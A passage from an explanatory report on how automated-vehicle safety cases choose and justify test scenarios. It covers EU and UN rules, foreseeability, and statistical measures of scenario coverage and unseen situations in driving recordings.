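The EU regulation requires manufacturers to generate scenarios beyond the minimum set. These must cover "reasonably foreseeable critical situations" within the ODD, including failures and traffic hazards, and manufacturers must document how they generated them. If the vehicle depends on help from a remote operator, the scenarios must include failures of that help.

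An appendix describes two ways to derive the scenarios. Experts can systematically identify hazardous events (the knowledge-based approach), or analysts can identify and classify the scenarios that occur in recorded data (the data-based approach). Either way, the analyst lists the objects in the ODD and pairs each one with the things it might do. An example table lists ten events for vehicles, such as cutting in or turning, three for pedestrians and six for cyclists. A second table matches events to the right response. For example, when a pedestrian crosses the road, the vehicle should yield, slow down or stop.

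These tables are only examples, but a manufacturer who copied them uncritically would inherit two gaps. The first table lists debris only as something lying still in the lane, so a ladder sliding off the roof of the car ahead doesn't quite fit. It also has four entries for animals, but the second table includes no response to them.

Scenarios described in words then need numerical parameter ranges. The manufacturer has to supply evidence for the ranges it chooses, for instance from data collection, accident research or studies of realistic driving. For critical scenarios, the regulation adds that the values "shouldn't be limited to values already observed in documented data bases", since a large fleet is likely to meet more extreme values than those recorded. Suppose a company has recorded 1,000 cut-ins, and the tightest left a gap of 12 metres. If future cut-ins come from the same traffic,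 each has about a one in 1,000 chance of being tighter than all of those. A fleet that meets 10,000 cut-ins should expect about ten that fall outside the recorded range.

The rule doesn't say how far beyond the data a manufacturer should go, and it says "should" where other parts of the annex say "shall". Physics can supply some limits, such as how fast a person can run. It can't say how a drunk driver will behave. (Whether the recordings themselves are sufficient is a separate problem, to which ISO 34502 gives an annex.)

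*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026. In the part on traffic scenarios, it replaced only a diagram of turning and crossing distances, leaving the cut-in thresholds and the duty to generate further scenarios unchanged. The larger change concerns automated valet parking, where a car parks itself. The EU had limited approvals of fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type per year, and it decided to lift that limit for valet parking first. In return, it added technical requirements and a separate list of test scenarios.

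Under the new list, testers place an object on the car's path in up to eight positions, including behind a curve and near the top of a ramp. They also cover a sensor while the car is driving, interrupt its wireless connection, and put objects with weak contrast or awkward reflections in its way. The approval authority can ask for additional scenarios from the ODD. At parking speeds, which may not exceed 30 km/h, the car must avoid all collisions with road users and obstacles in its direction of travel, and the time thresholds for cut-ins on the road do not apply.

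The object on the path in these tests is the "smallest relevant object", which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies this object, so a system that can't detect a crawling toddler could pass with an older child as its smallest relevant object. The general duty to avoid all collisions would still cover the toddler, but this test wouldn't reveal that the system can't detect one.

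### Two meanings of "critical scenario"

ISO 34502 defines a critical scenario as one that includes at least one risk factor, meaning a condition that makes harm more likely or more severe. EU law uses the same term for scenarios related to edge cases and "operational insufficiencies" that lead the ADS into emergency operation. It gives unexpected conditions "with an exceptionally low probability of occurrence" as an example of edge cases.

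ISO 34502 and the EU can classify driving in ordinary rain differently. Rain makes a collision more likely, so the scenario is critical under ISO 34502. If the vehicle slows down and carries on, the EU would class the scenario as nominal, its term for foreseeable situations that produce normal operation. The EU's category also depends partly on the vehicle, since one that notices a cut-in early may need only gentle braking, while another has to make an emergency stop.

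The two definitions can produce very different coverage figures for the same tests. Suppose 600 scenarios contain a risk factor, and 50 of those lead to emergency operation. A manufacturer that tests 570 of the 600 has covered 95% of critical scenarios in ISO's sense. If the 30 it left out are all among the 50, it has covered only 40% in the EU's sense. A safety case that reports coverage of critical scenarios needs to state which definition it uses, and an authority shouldn't accept a figure calculated under one definition as evidence of coverage under the other.

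EU law requires manufacturers to cover critical situations that are reasonably foreseeable, yet its own example of a critical scenario involves unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability. Perhaps the best reading is that the kind of event has to be foreseeable, even if each instance is unlikely. For example, manufacturers can foresee that loads will fall off trucks, even though no one expects a mattress to fall off a truck on a given day.

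### What the UN rules ask for

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is meant for countries where an authority approves vehicle types before sale, including EU members and Japan. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States and China. A GTR is a non-binding template, and each country decides whether and how to write it into its own law (Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, 2026).

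Regulation No. 185 isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July 2026 that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object within six months.

Both sets of rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management system and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the meeting reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum. The same source adds that manufacturers must validate their vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. Regulators then audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions.

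The negotiators worked on an annex for identifying scenarios that starts from the ODD. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a January 2026 paper on it, "ODD-based Behavioural Competencies and Scenario Identification Approach". Behavioural competencies are the things a vehicle must be able to do in its ODD, such as giving way at a junction. Like the EU's pairing of objects with events, this approach depends on what people remembered to include in the ODD.

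Negotiators are writing a separate guidance document to explain what the rules mean in practice. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises several European Commission proposals for it, dated 30 April 2026. One would let assessors evaluate coverage by operating environment, behavioural competencies, scenario types and rules of the road, and by how these depend on each other. According to a footnote, none of the four can robustly document coverage alone. This is fair, since a vehicle could show every competency in daylight without being tested at night. But the summary gives no threshold, even for the four combined.

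Under another proposal, the other road users in a test are representative if they show a sufficiently broad range of real behaviour relevant to the ODD. This "Noah's Ark" sense of the word requires variety but not realistic frequencies, so calculating an accident rate from such tests requires separate exposure figures.

A third proposal, on tests of the vehicle's fallback response, encourages manufacturers to explain why they chose their scenarios and why they consider the number sufficient. The drafters removed this passage's references to statistical methods for calculating sample size. A manufacturer could still use such methods, but an authority would have a weaker basis for objecting if the manufacturer offered only a verbal explanation.

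Authorities may also run their own confirmatory tests inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. Under a further European Commission proposal, the choice of scenarios would depend on the vehicle's features, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case. Choosing scenarios this way is good for checking the manufacturer's claims but less useful for finding what the manufacturer missed, because an assessor who picks from the manufacturer's list starts with the same omissions.

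The guidance is unfinished. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) states that the forum may adopt it in March 2027. The rules also have gaps. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK pointed out in September 2026 that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no specific provision for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions have no matching requirement.

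### Moving into a new area

Taxi companies usually start in part of a city and expand. Requiring a new set of scenarios for every new street would make expansion very slow, but without any new scenarios the safety case would soon cover only part of the area where the taxis drive. The sensible rule is that the old scenarios are enough when the new area contains nothing relevantly new, but "relevantly new" is hard to define.

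In April 2026, WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, proposed changing the condition "no new behaviours or traffic flows" in a draft of the UN guidance on ODDs in safety cases. WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) would make the condition refer to traffic density and types of "dynamic element" as well as behaviours. It would also mention traffic behaviour separately, alongside traffic laws, on the grounds that an ODD doesn't define how traffic behaves.

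The wording of this condition would matter if an authority applied it to a taxi company's expansion. A neighbouring district might have the same road types, speed limits and weather as the current one, and so fall within the same ODD, but still differ in ways that comparing road types and weather would not show. If people there ride electric scooters, the district has a new type of dynamic element, and if drivers habitually edge into junctions before their light turns green, it has a new behaviour.

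WMG's version is better for this reason, but a company can only report that there are no new behaviours if it has looked for them. A week of recording might show the scooters but miss the annual street festival. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade group representing most manufacturers that sell cars in the United States, however, wants guidance that doesn't require full recertification for incremental changes to an ODD. A reasonable compromise might be to let the company reuse its old results but require it to observe the new area first, with more observation for a bigger change. The authority would still have to decide how much observation is enough.

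### Foreseeable and preventable

No vehicle can avoid every collision, so regulators need a way to decide which ones it must avoid. Balcombe's slides give a version of the test, that an automated vehicle shall not cause accidents that are "rationally foreseeable and preventable". The duty applies only if a scenario meets both conditions, and people can disagree about whether it meets either one.

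Whether an event is foreseeable depends on how specifically it is described. Hardly anyone would predict that a pink sofa will fall off a trailer on a particular bridge, but it is easy to predict that an object will fall off the vehicle ahead. A manufacturer that wants to exclude an accident from its duty will prefer a specific description, and a lawyer for the injured person will prefer a general one. The word "reasonably" in the EU and UN rules is supposed to prevent a manufacturer from using its own lack of imagination as an excuse, but it doesn't specify how general the description should be. Using the scenario class seems fairest, since the safety case already relies on classes when it treats one tested cut-in as representative of others.

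In practice, the manufacturer first decides what is foreseeable, and an authority reviews the decision. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the UN rules don't specify how to quantify foreseeability or how many scenarios are enough, and that manufacturers therefore face "an infinite test space". The rules do lack such a measure, but this could just as easily help a manufacturer that wants to stop testing early, because the authority has no figure to prove that it tested too little.

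UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, includes guidance on critical traffic scenarios in an annex. The regulation uses models of a competent and careful human driver to determine whether a collision is preventable. In one model, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk once another car has drifted noticeably from the centre of its lane, another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, and 0.6 seconds more to reach a deceleration of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

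At a closing speed of 40 km/h, putting these figures into the EU's cut-in formula gives the model driver a required time of 11.1/(2 × 7.6) + 1.15 + 0.3 = 2.18 seconds from the moment the drift becomes noticeable. If the other car then takes 0.7 seconds to get 30 centimetres inside the lane, where the EU starts measuring, the driver would still need about 1.5 seconds. The EU threshold is only 1.18 seconds, since the formula assumes that an automated vehicle reacts much faster than the model driver, though it brakes less hard. EU law would therefore require a fully automated vehicle to prevent a crash when a car cuts in with 1.3 seconds to collision, even though the model driver could not.

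Such a model may underestimate real drivers in some situations and overestimate them in others. A careful driver who sees a slow truck in the next lane, with a car closing up behind it, may ease off before the car starts to change lanes. The model responds only once the car drifts out of its lane, so it could treat a collision as unavoidable that the careful driver would have avoided. But the model also brakes hard every time without hesitating, whereas real drivers sometimes hesitate. Its fixed reaction time ignores differences between people, and in the same person from day to day. To find out which of these errors is larger, researchers have to compare the model with recordings of real drivers in near-crashes rather than in ordinary driving, because the model is meant for emergencies.

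The newer UN rules keep the competent and careful driver as a general standard without prescribing a model. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs calls for manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply the concept. They may compare the vehicle with a reference driver or describe the behaviour expected of it, and the guidance does not favour either approach. This avoids writing a doubtful model into law, but two manufacturers could exclude different collisions as unpreventable and both comply.

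Both sides of the American debate find the standard, a comparison with a careful driver, hard to apply. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked for views on the draft GTR in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation replied that the comparison lacks objective measurement criteria. Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products, supported the comparison as a concept but found it insufficient without such criteria.

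The French transport directorate DGITM (2022) went further in questioning the test, arguing that scenarios shouldn't be limited to those that are reasonably foreseeable and that the vehicle could avoid. There are good reasons for this. A safety case can examine unavoidable collisions without counting their outcomes towards its pass mark, and their severity matters because hitting someone at 20 km/h is much less dangerous than hitting them at 50. A developer that only tests what it considers foreseeable also isn't looking for the unknown hazards it is supposed to find under ISO 21448.

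### Who should choose the scenarios

The best argument for letting manufacturers choose the scenarios is that they know their own systems. An official list can include a pedestrian at dusk, but not the particular sort of pedestrian that one company's network fails to recognise, at least until the company reveals the weakness. Fixed lists also encourage manufacturers to optimise for the listed cases. A shuttle that follows one route at low speed also needs different tests from a motorway truck. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* includes a proposal that each safety case must fit its own system and ODD and be assessed on its merits.

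The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants regulators to set safety objectives and leave the methods to companies, because many have already invested in processes organised differently from the UN's. It also doubts that outside testers have the technical capacity to assess a vehicle across the full range of real situations. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026), which represents the officials who license drivers and register vehicles, also favours performance requirements over prescriptive ones.

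American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator mostly intervenes after the vehicles are on the road. Consumer Reports worries that a safety case in that system could become an "unreviewed self-attestation", so it wants an independent assessment by the agency or outside experts. This matters particularly for the choice of scenarios, because a missing scenario, unlike a bad braking result, doesn't show up in the test data. People who overlooked a scenario in the design are also the most likely to overlook it in the tests, and the company has a financial interest in considering its list complete.

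These arguments are mostly about different parts of choosing scenarios. The manufacturer is best placed to find scenarios that follow from its system's weaknesses. An authority can set a minimum list that every manufacturer must cover, as the EU does. DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024) treats a limited list of essential scenarios as a complement to methods for generating more, which draw partly on experience from vehicles in service. To find scenarios missing from both the authority's list and the manufacturer's analysis, an assessor needs sources that the manufacturer didn't choose.

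Other companies' failures would be an obvious source of scenarios. An assessor who has seen one taxi fail to recognise a person carrying a mattress could ask every later applicant to test for it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects to this. To protect trade secrets, it wants assessors to apply the regulation without being influenced by what they learned from a competitor's system. An assessor could probably share the mattress scenario without revealing anyone's source code. If authorities accept the objection in full, each manufacturer will have to discover the same hazard for itself, in some cases on the road.

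## Recorded driving as evidence of coverage

A taxi company can also look for missing scenarios in recordings of real traffic, which capture events whether or not an expert had thought of them. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) warn in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* that the length of such recordings, which companies often report, can be deceptive, because each further mile on the same quiet motorways adds less evidence than the one before. To use recordings in a safety case, the company has to cut them into scenarios, sort these into classes, and argue that it has found nearly all the classes its taxis will meet.

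### From driving logs to scenario classes

A driving log lists the positions and speeds of nearby road users at short intervals. Researchers can find scenarios in it by writing rules. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) uses rules written in a temporal logic, a formal language for describing change over time. A vehicle counts as driving through a junction if its road is a junction for at least 80% of the time stamps in a segment of the log. A pedestrian counts as crossing if at any moment they are in the vehicle's lane and at most 10 metres ahead. Each rule detects one feature, and the combination of features defines the segment's class. With *n* independent yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ classes, so the researchers arranged the features in a tree that excludes impossible combinations, such as a lane change on a road with one lane.

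The thresholds in such rules affect what the company finds. A pedestrian who clears the lane while the taxi is still 15 metres away, about one second's driving at 50 km/h, doesn't count as crossing under this rule.

A company can instead let a neural network form the classes. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier et al., 2025) describes a network trained to assign three seconds of movement by up to nine vehicles to the most similar of a fixed set of representative scenarios. This can produce groups that nobody has named. But the researchers chose the number of groups, and the network received only positions and speeds, so it could not distinguish a car with a loose mattress on its roof from any other car.

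### Scenarios against the ODD and against the data

Once a company has its classes, it can ask whether the scenarios cover the ODD and whether they cover what is in the recordings. de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, call these type I and type II coverage. For type I, they attach tags to the scenarios for relevant aspects of the ODD, and count how often each tag occurs in each class:

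Coverage_tag(n) = (1 / (n·|L|·|C|)) · Σ_L Σ_C min(n, N(L, C))

Here |L| is the number of tags, |C| is the number of classes, and N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in class C with tag L. The company chooses *n*, the number of examples it wants of each tag-class pair. Because of the minimum, extra examples of one pair can't make up for a shortage of another.

They tried this on highD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways, with more than 40,000 km of driving. They treated each vehicle in turn as the automated one, assumed it could see 100 metres, and searched for ten classes of scenario. This produced about 237,000 scenarios, including 102,308 with a vehicle ahead cruising in its lane, 2,992 cut-ins and 819 merges into an occupied lane. Pairing the ten classes with 18 tags gave 180 pairs. Each pair occurred at least ten times, so coverage for *n* = 10 was 100%. For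 *n* = 100, nine pairs fell short, and their counts brought coverage down to 96.6%. The rarest pair, in which the vehicle changes lanes ahead of another vehicle while a nearby vehicle moves to the right, occurred only 12 times. A safety case needs to examine such situations, but their scarcity barely lowers the coverage figure.

For type II, the simplest measure is the share of recorded moments that belong to some scenario:

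Coverage_time(n) = (1 / (n·|T|)) · Σ_t min(n, M(t))

|T| is the number of recorded moments and M(t) is the number of scenarios under way at moment *t*. For *n* = 1, the result was about 75%. In the other 25% of moments, no nearby vehicle fitted any of the ten descriptions. Adding a single class for "no leading vehicle" would raise the figure to 100%. As de Gelder and colleagues point out, so would two classes called "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", which would be useless for testing.

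It is harder to reach 100% by counting road users:

Coverage_actor = |A ∩ B| / |A|

A is the set of relevant road users, for example everyone within a certain distance, and B is the set of those with a main part in some scenario. Coverage was complete for vehicles ahead in the same lane within 10 metres but not within 15 metres, because in traffic jams the second car ahead can be that close and none of the ten classes gives it a main part. Coverage fell substantially when the researchers included neighbouring lanes or vehicles behind. A fourth measure also accounts for how long each road user takes part, since a car may belong to a scenario when far away but to none when close.

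The two types of coverage conflict, because a company that adds rare classes to account for more of its data also adds pairs with few examples, which lowers its coverage of the ODD. Faulty detection can also raise a score, since a cut-in detected by mistake counts as covering a moment just as a real one does.

De Gelder and colleagues distinguish these coverage measures from completeness. Type I completeness means that the driving data contain all relevant details of the ODD, and type II means that the scenarios describe all relevant details in the data. Every coverage figure could be high even if the recording equipment missed a vehicle. The highD trajectories include only cars and trucks, so all four measures would omit a ladder lying in the lane, and none of the 18 tags refers to weather or light. De Gelder and colleagues leave to future research how to measure completeness and how well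 an ODD covers the target operational domain.

Measuring coverage of the ODD can also be useful before testing begins. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) proposes a similar count of how many examples of each road context appear in a route planner's training data. A context with few examples would be a sensible place to look for failures.

### How long to wait for a rare class

None of these measures estimates what the recordings have missed. Researchers have proposed several statistical tests of whether a company has recorded enough. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treated this question as a coupon collector's problem. A company can calculate how many encounters it will probably take to see every class, just as someone who collects picture cards from cereal packets can calculate how many packets it will probably take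 to get the full set.

If a class has probability *p* at each encounter, the chance of missing it in *n* independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

A scenario class that occurs once in a million encounters takes about three million encounters to see at least once with 95% probability. The highD recordings produced about six scenarios per kilometre, and at that rate three million scenarios would take about 500,000 km of driving.

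Hauer and colleagues used simulation to estimate how many recorded scenarios are needed when there are many classes with different probabilities. The computer draws classes at random until each has appeared, repeats this many times, and finds the number of draws that was enough in 95% of the runs. The analyst allows for an unknown class by adding an imaginary one with a chosen probability. A company that has recorded at least the resulting number of scenarios can be 95% confident of having seen any given class at least as common as the imaginary one.

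That confidence applies to one unknown class, and there may be many. Suppose 1,000 unknown classes each have a probability of one in a million. After three million encounters, the company should expect to have missed about 50 of them. It would need about 9.9 million encounters for a 95% chance of seeing them all. The analyst also chooses the imaginary class's probability, so the method shows how much data a given target requires but gives no evidence of how many rare classes exist.

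Hauer and colleagues found that the number of known classes hardly mattered. For an imaginary class with a probability of one in 1,000, the simulation required 2,991 scenarios with 15 known classes and 3,001 with 45. But they used artificial data. Roßberg and colleagues applied the method to highD, with these results:

| Known classes | Unknown class: 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
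| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

In the first column, going from 64 to 128 classes multiplies the number of scenarios required by almost eight. That number depends largely on the rarest class, and with finer classes some of the known ones become rarer than the imaginary one. A class with one member among the 9,841 training scenarios has an estimated probability of about one in 10,000, and that class alone requires about 29,500 scenarios. By the one-in-1,000 standard, the 9,841 scenarios are more than enough if the analyst uses 64 classes, but less than a third of what is needed with 128.

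The figures are approximate, because Roßberg and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations but their precision target required trillions. They had also balanced the data so that staying in lane, moving left and moving right were about equally common. Balanced data suits training a network, but the proportions no longer match those on the motorway, so a company can't use the table to work out how far to drive there.

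### Whether the distributions have settled

A company may have seen plenty of cut-ins and still not know how gaps and speeds vary among them. In a 2019 paper that the later work on coverage metrics briefly describes, de Gelder and other colleagues measured whether the estimated distribution of such parameters had become accurate. Their measure was an approximation of the mean integrated squared error:

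MISE = E ∫ (f̂(x) − f(x))² dx

The true distribution is *f*, and f̂ is the estimate from the recordings. Since *f* is unknown, the analyst has to approximate the error in f̂ from the data. A company can stop recording when the error is small enough, although de Gelder and colleagues note that this kind of measure can never reach 100%.

With a standard smooth estimate of the distribution, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/(4+d)), where *n* is the amount of data and *d* is the number of parameters. To cut the error to a tenth, a company needs about 18 times as much data for one parameter and 100 times as much for four.

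A more serious weakness for a safety case is that the error depends mostly on common values. Suppose that 99.9% of cut-ins have gaps spread evenly between 10 and 60 metres, and the other 0.1% have gaps between 5 and 10 metres. An estimate that misses the short gaps has an integrated squared error of about 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. An estimate that is wrong by 1% throughout the common range has an error of about 2 × 10⁻⁶, roughly nine times as large. The distribution can therefore look settled while missing the most dangerous cut-ins. This makes a settled distribution poor evidence about extremes, though it is still good evidence for the exposures used to weight test results.

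### Estimating the unseen share

The unseen share is the probability that the next situation belongs to a class absent from the data so far. The statistician I. J. Good published a simple estimate of it in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's:

unseen share ≈ f₁/n

Here f₁ is the number of classes that occur exactly once in *n* records. If a company has recorded 10,000 encounters and 30 classes occur once each, the estimate f₁/*n* is 0.3%.

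This estimate works because a record whose class appears only once in the 10,000 would have been new to a company that had recorded the other 9,999. There are 30 such records, so if the next encounter comes from the same traffic, it should have about a 30 in 10,000 chance of being new. Unlike the coupon-collector calculation, this estimate uses the recordings as evidence about classes that nobody has seen. It also improves on counting surprise-free years, as Kaplan and Garrick did for their "other" category, because recent discoveries raise the estimate.

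Even with an unseen share of 0.3%, a fleet that has a million encounters should expect about 3,000 in classes absent from the recordings, less any that it learns to recognise along the way. The estimate also doesn't measure how dangerous those encounters would be.

The estimate is also not very precise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case expected squared error between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, where n is the number of records. For 10,000 records, that corresponds to an error of about 0.8 percentage points, more than twice the estimate in the example. The error will usually be smaller when few classes occur only once, but a company that wants a guarantee for every possible distribution can't rely on that. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) applies the same estimate to the training data of language models. For 10,000 records, its bound allows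 up to a 5% chance that the unseen share is at least 1.7 percentage points above its expected value. A cautious company would therefore have to allow for an unseen share of 2% or more.

More data reduce the absolute error, but the estimate can still be wrong by a large factor when the true share is tiny. Such an error matters in a safety case because a fleet may be acceptable if one situation in a million is unseen, but not if one in 10,000 is. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no estimator is consistent for every distribution, so the estimate has to rest on some assumption about the distribution.

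### How finely to draw the classes

All three tests depend on where one class ends and the next begins. Schallau and colleagues measured how strongly this affects simple coverage. They recorded 100 simulated drives of five minutes each, cut them into 113,767 segments, and classified the same segments with different sets of features:

| Features that define the classes | Classes observed |
|---|---|
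| Road layout and signs | 100% |
| Weather, light and traffic density | 97% |
| Pedestrians crossing in different conditions | over 90% |
| Movements of other road users | 72% |
| Road layout and movements of other road users | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

With all features included, 3,702 classes never appeared. Some may be impossible, since the tree gives only an upper limit on the number of classes. Others were missing because of how the simulated cars drove. They overtook in only 0.25% of the segments on multi-lane roads, and all five missing combinations of movements there included overtaking. Among the classes that combine road layout with other road users' movements, the 15 most common contained about three quarters of all segments, and the other 160 observed classes contained the rest.

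Finer classes also increase the unseen share. If a company splits its classes by weather and light, many of the new classes will occur only once, and the estimate for the same 10,000 encounters might rise from 0.3% to 9%. The estimate now measures the chance of meeting a new combination of manoeuvre, weather and light, rather than just a new kind of manoeuvre. Similarly, splitting 2,992 cut-ins into six equal classes leaves about 500 in each, which raises the expected error of a one-parameter distribution about fourfold.

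Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the unseen share to classes with too few examples. Their measure is the total probability of all classes with fewer than τ records:

Bₙ(τ) = Σₓ P(x)·1{Nₙ(x) < τ}

The under-supported share is the total probability of all classes with fewer than τ records. This measure is useful because one recording of a cyclist in low sun is weak evidence that a vehicle handles such cyclists reliably. In a test on data from wearable motion sensors, adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement to the class definitions increased the number of observed classes from 14 to 78 and raised the under-supported share. With still finer classes, about 95% of the probability lay in classes with fewer than five records.

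They found about the same figure for diagnoses in 275 hospital admissions and took this as a sign that the method is general. But defining finer classes can push the share towards 100% in any dataset, so the agreement is weak evidence that the two fields have anything in common. They also calculated their results from observed frequencies, which assign no probability to classes that never occurred, so the 95% describes classes with few recorded examples and excludes those with none.

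How fine the classes need to be depends on the system, so a company can't settle it from recordings of traffic alone. It can at least choose the classes before it calculates an unseen share, since choosing them afterwards would let it get almost any figure it likes. It can also report the result for both coarser and finer classes.

### Independent draws from future traffic

The formulas also treat every record as an independent draw from the traffic that the vehicle will meet, but real recordings contain groups of related records. When one car overtakes another in highD, the manoeuvre can produce two scenarios, one from each car's viewpoint. Schallau and colleagues analysed each drive from the viewpoint of every vehicle, which turned about eight hours of simulated time into 1,104 hours of driving data. Each drive had a single map, time of day and weather setting, so their 113,767 segments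 contain 100 independent draws of the weather.

Clumped encounters tend to make the estimate of the unseen share too low. If a company sent two cars out in convoy and counted every encounter twice, no class would occur exactly once and the estimate would fall to zero. The sensor data used by Pal and colleagues have a milder form of this problem. In one dataset, 1,533 five-second windows came from two people, and a new window began every two and a half seconds, so neighbouring windows shared half their measurements. A company can reduce the problem by counting each event once, or by counting the number of separate days or places in which a class occurs.

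Even independent records may come from unrepresentative traffic. Ten thousand encounters recorded in July could correctly show that only a tiny share of July encounters remains unseen, but if they include no snow, that estimate would be badly wrong for January. HighD covers over 100,000 vehicles but only six locations, so it is a small sample of road layouts. Crash records add some of the dangerous events that are rare in ordinary driving, but they have their own selection problems.

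A company can test the assumption by estimating the unseen share from its recordings up to September, then measuring what share of October's encounters belong to new classes. If the estimate was 0.3% and the measured share is 2%, either the traffic changed or the records were too dependent on each other. Doing the same with a new district would give an authority more useful evidence than the company's assurance that the area has no new behaviours. The result still depends on the classification, because if every pedestrian is classed as "pedestrian", a person carrying a mattress will never be counted as new.

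### Newer ways to measure coverage

When a test engineer divides a continuous quantity into intervals and tests one value from each, the result may not hold for the rest of the interval. Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, therefore propose reporting this discretisation error alongside coverage. A tested value contributes the probability of its interval:

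P(a ≤ X ≤ b) = ∫ₐᵇ f(x) dx

The second figure is the variance within the intervals, which shows how far real values lie from the tested ones. Two developers could both report 100% coverage, one with three wide intervals and the other with 300 narrow ones, and only the variance would distinguish them.

Weissensteiner and Stettinger used recordings of an intersection from the INTERACTION dataset to estimate distributions of speed, heading, lateral position and starting time for two logical scenarios. Choosing test values according to these distributions, rather than spreading them evenly, took 83% fewer test cases in one scenario and 76% fewer in the other for the same weighted variance. The savings come from allowing larger errors where values are rare. For example, if 2% of cut-ins have gaps between 10 and 20 metres, one successful test at 15 metres adds two percentage points of coverage,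 even if the vehicle would crash at 11 metres. Wide intervals for rare values are efficient for estimating average performance, but a safety case about rare situations needs narrow intervals for those values. Weissensteiner and Stettinger also sketch an acceptance rule that requires at least 93.3% coverage at a residual risk of 0.02 on their scale. The rule is an illustration and doesn't show that 93.3% coverage would be safe.

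Single parameters also don't capture how several road users are arranged. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, represent a traffic scene as a graph, in which each road user is a node and the links record whether one is leading, following, alongside or oncoming to another. A computer searches the graph for 18 hand-defined patterns, such as a cut-in or a line of vehicles at an intersection. Mühlenstädt and Bause compared 17,000 real scenes from six US cities, from the Argoverse 2 dataset, with 2,050 scenes from the driving simulator CARLA. The patterns covered 62% of the nodes overall.

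The comparison identified specific gaps in the simulated data. A vehicle ahead moved out of the lane at an intersection in 8.2% of the real scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones (about six scenes). Following and overtaking occurred together in 15.2% of real scenes and 1.8% of simulated ones. Even when a pattern appeared in both datasets, some common speeds were nearly absent from the simulation. These findings are more useful than the 62% because a tester can use them to decide what to add. But because the simulation is compared only with the real scenes, anything missing from those scenes can't show up as a gap.

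Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network, without using the 18 patterns, to place similar scenes close together in an abstract space. A tester could search that space for regions with many real scenes and no simulated ones, which might reveal arrangements that nobody had defined. However, the network's inputs don't include weather or light, and Mühlenstädt and Bause don't report a coverage figure from this method.

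The work of labelling can limit how much of a large fleet's data anyone classifies. *SCOUT*, from Stanford and the automated-vehicle company Nuro, used 90,000 fleet scenes and 68 types of traffic conflict. It trained a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, on 10,000 labelled scenes and used it to label the other 80,000. It then trained a smaller model to reproduce those labels from data that the vehicle's own perception software had already computed. The smaller model took 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 seconds for the larger one and 10 to 15 minutes for a person. Its average F1 score, which combines missed conflicts and false alarms into one figure between 0 and 1, was 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the larger model.

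Those scores measure agreement with a mostly automated annotator, whose labels the researchers treated as human ones. Errors that are tolerable on average can be serious for rare classes. Suppose a conflict occurs in one scene in 10,000, and the labeller wrongly reports it in one scene in 1,000. A set of 90,000 scenes would contain about nine real conflicts and about 90 false reports, and the company could consider the class well covered without having looked at a real example. The pipeline could also miss a hazard that the vehicle neither detected nor reacted to, because it selects scenes using signals of an interesting event, such as hard braking or a short distance to collision.

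A company that finds a gap in coverage can wait until it records an example on the road, or it can create one. *Scenario Coverage*, by Nuro's Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh (2026), shows a synthetic scene generated from a written description to fill such a gap. The company can use the scene to test the vehicle's response, but the scene adds no evidence about how often the situation occurs, so the company should leave it out when estimating exposure or the unseen share.

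Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt argue that using recorded drives directly as test cases is generally equivalent to testing at random, and that each new system needs new test cases. A drive that was difficult for last year's taxi may be easy for this year's if the new one brakes earlier. The recording still shows that the situation occurs in traffic, but someone has to find the version of it that is hard for the new taxi.

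## What statistics can prove from trouble-free testing

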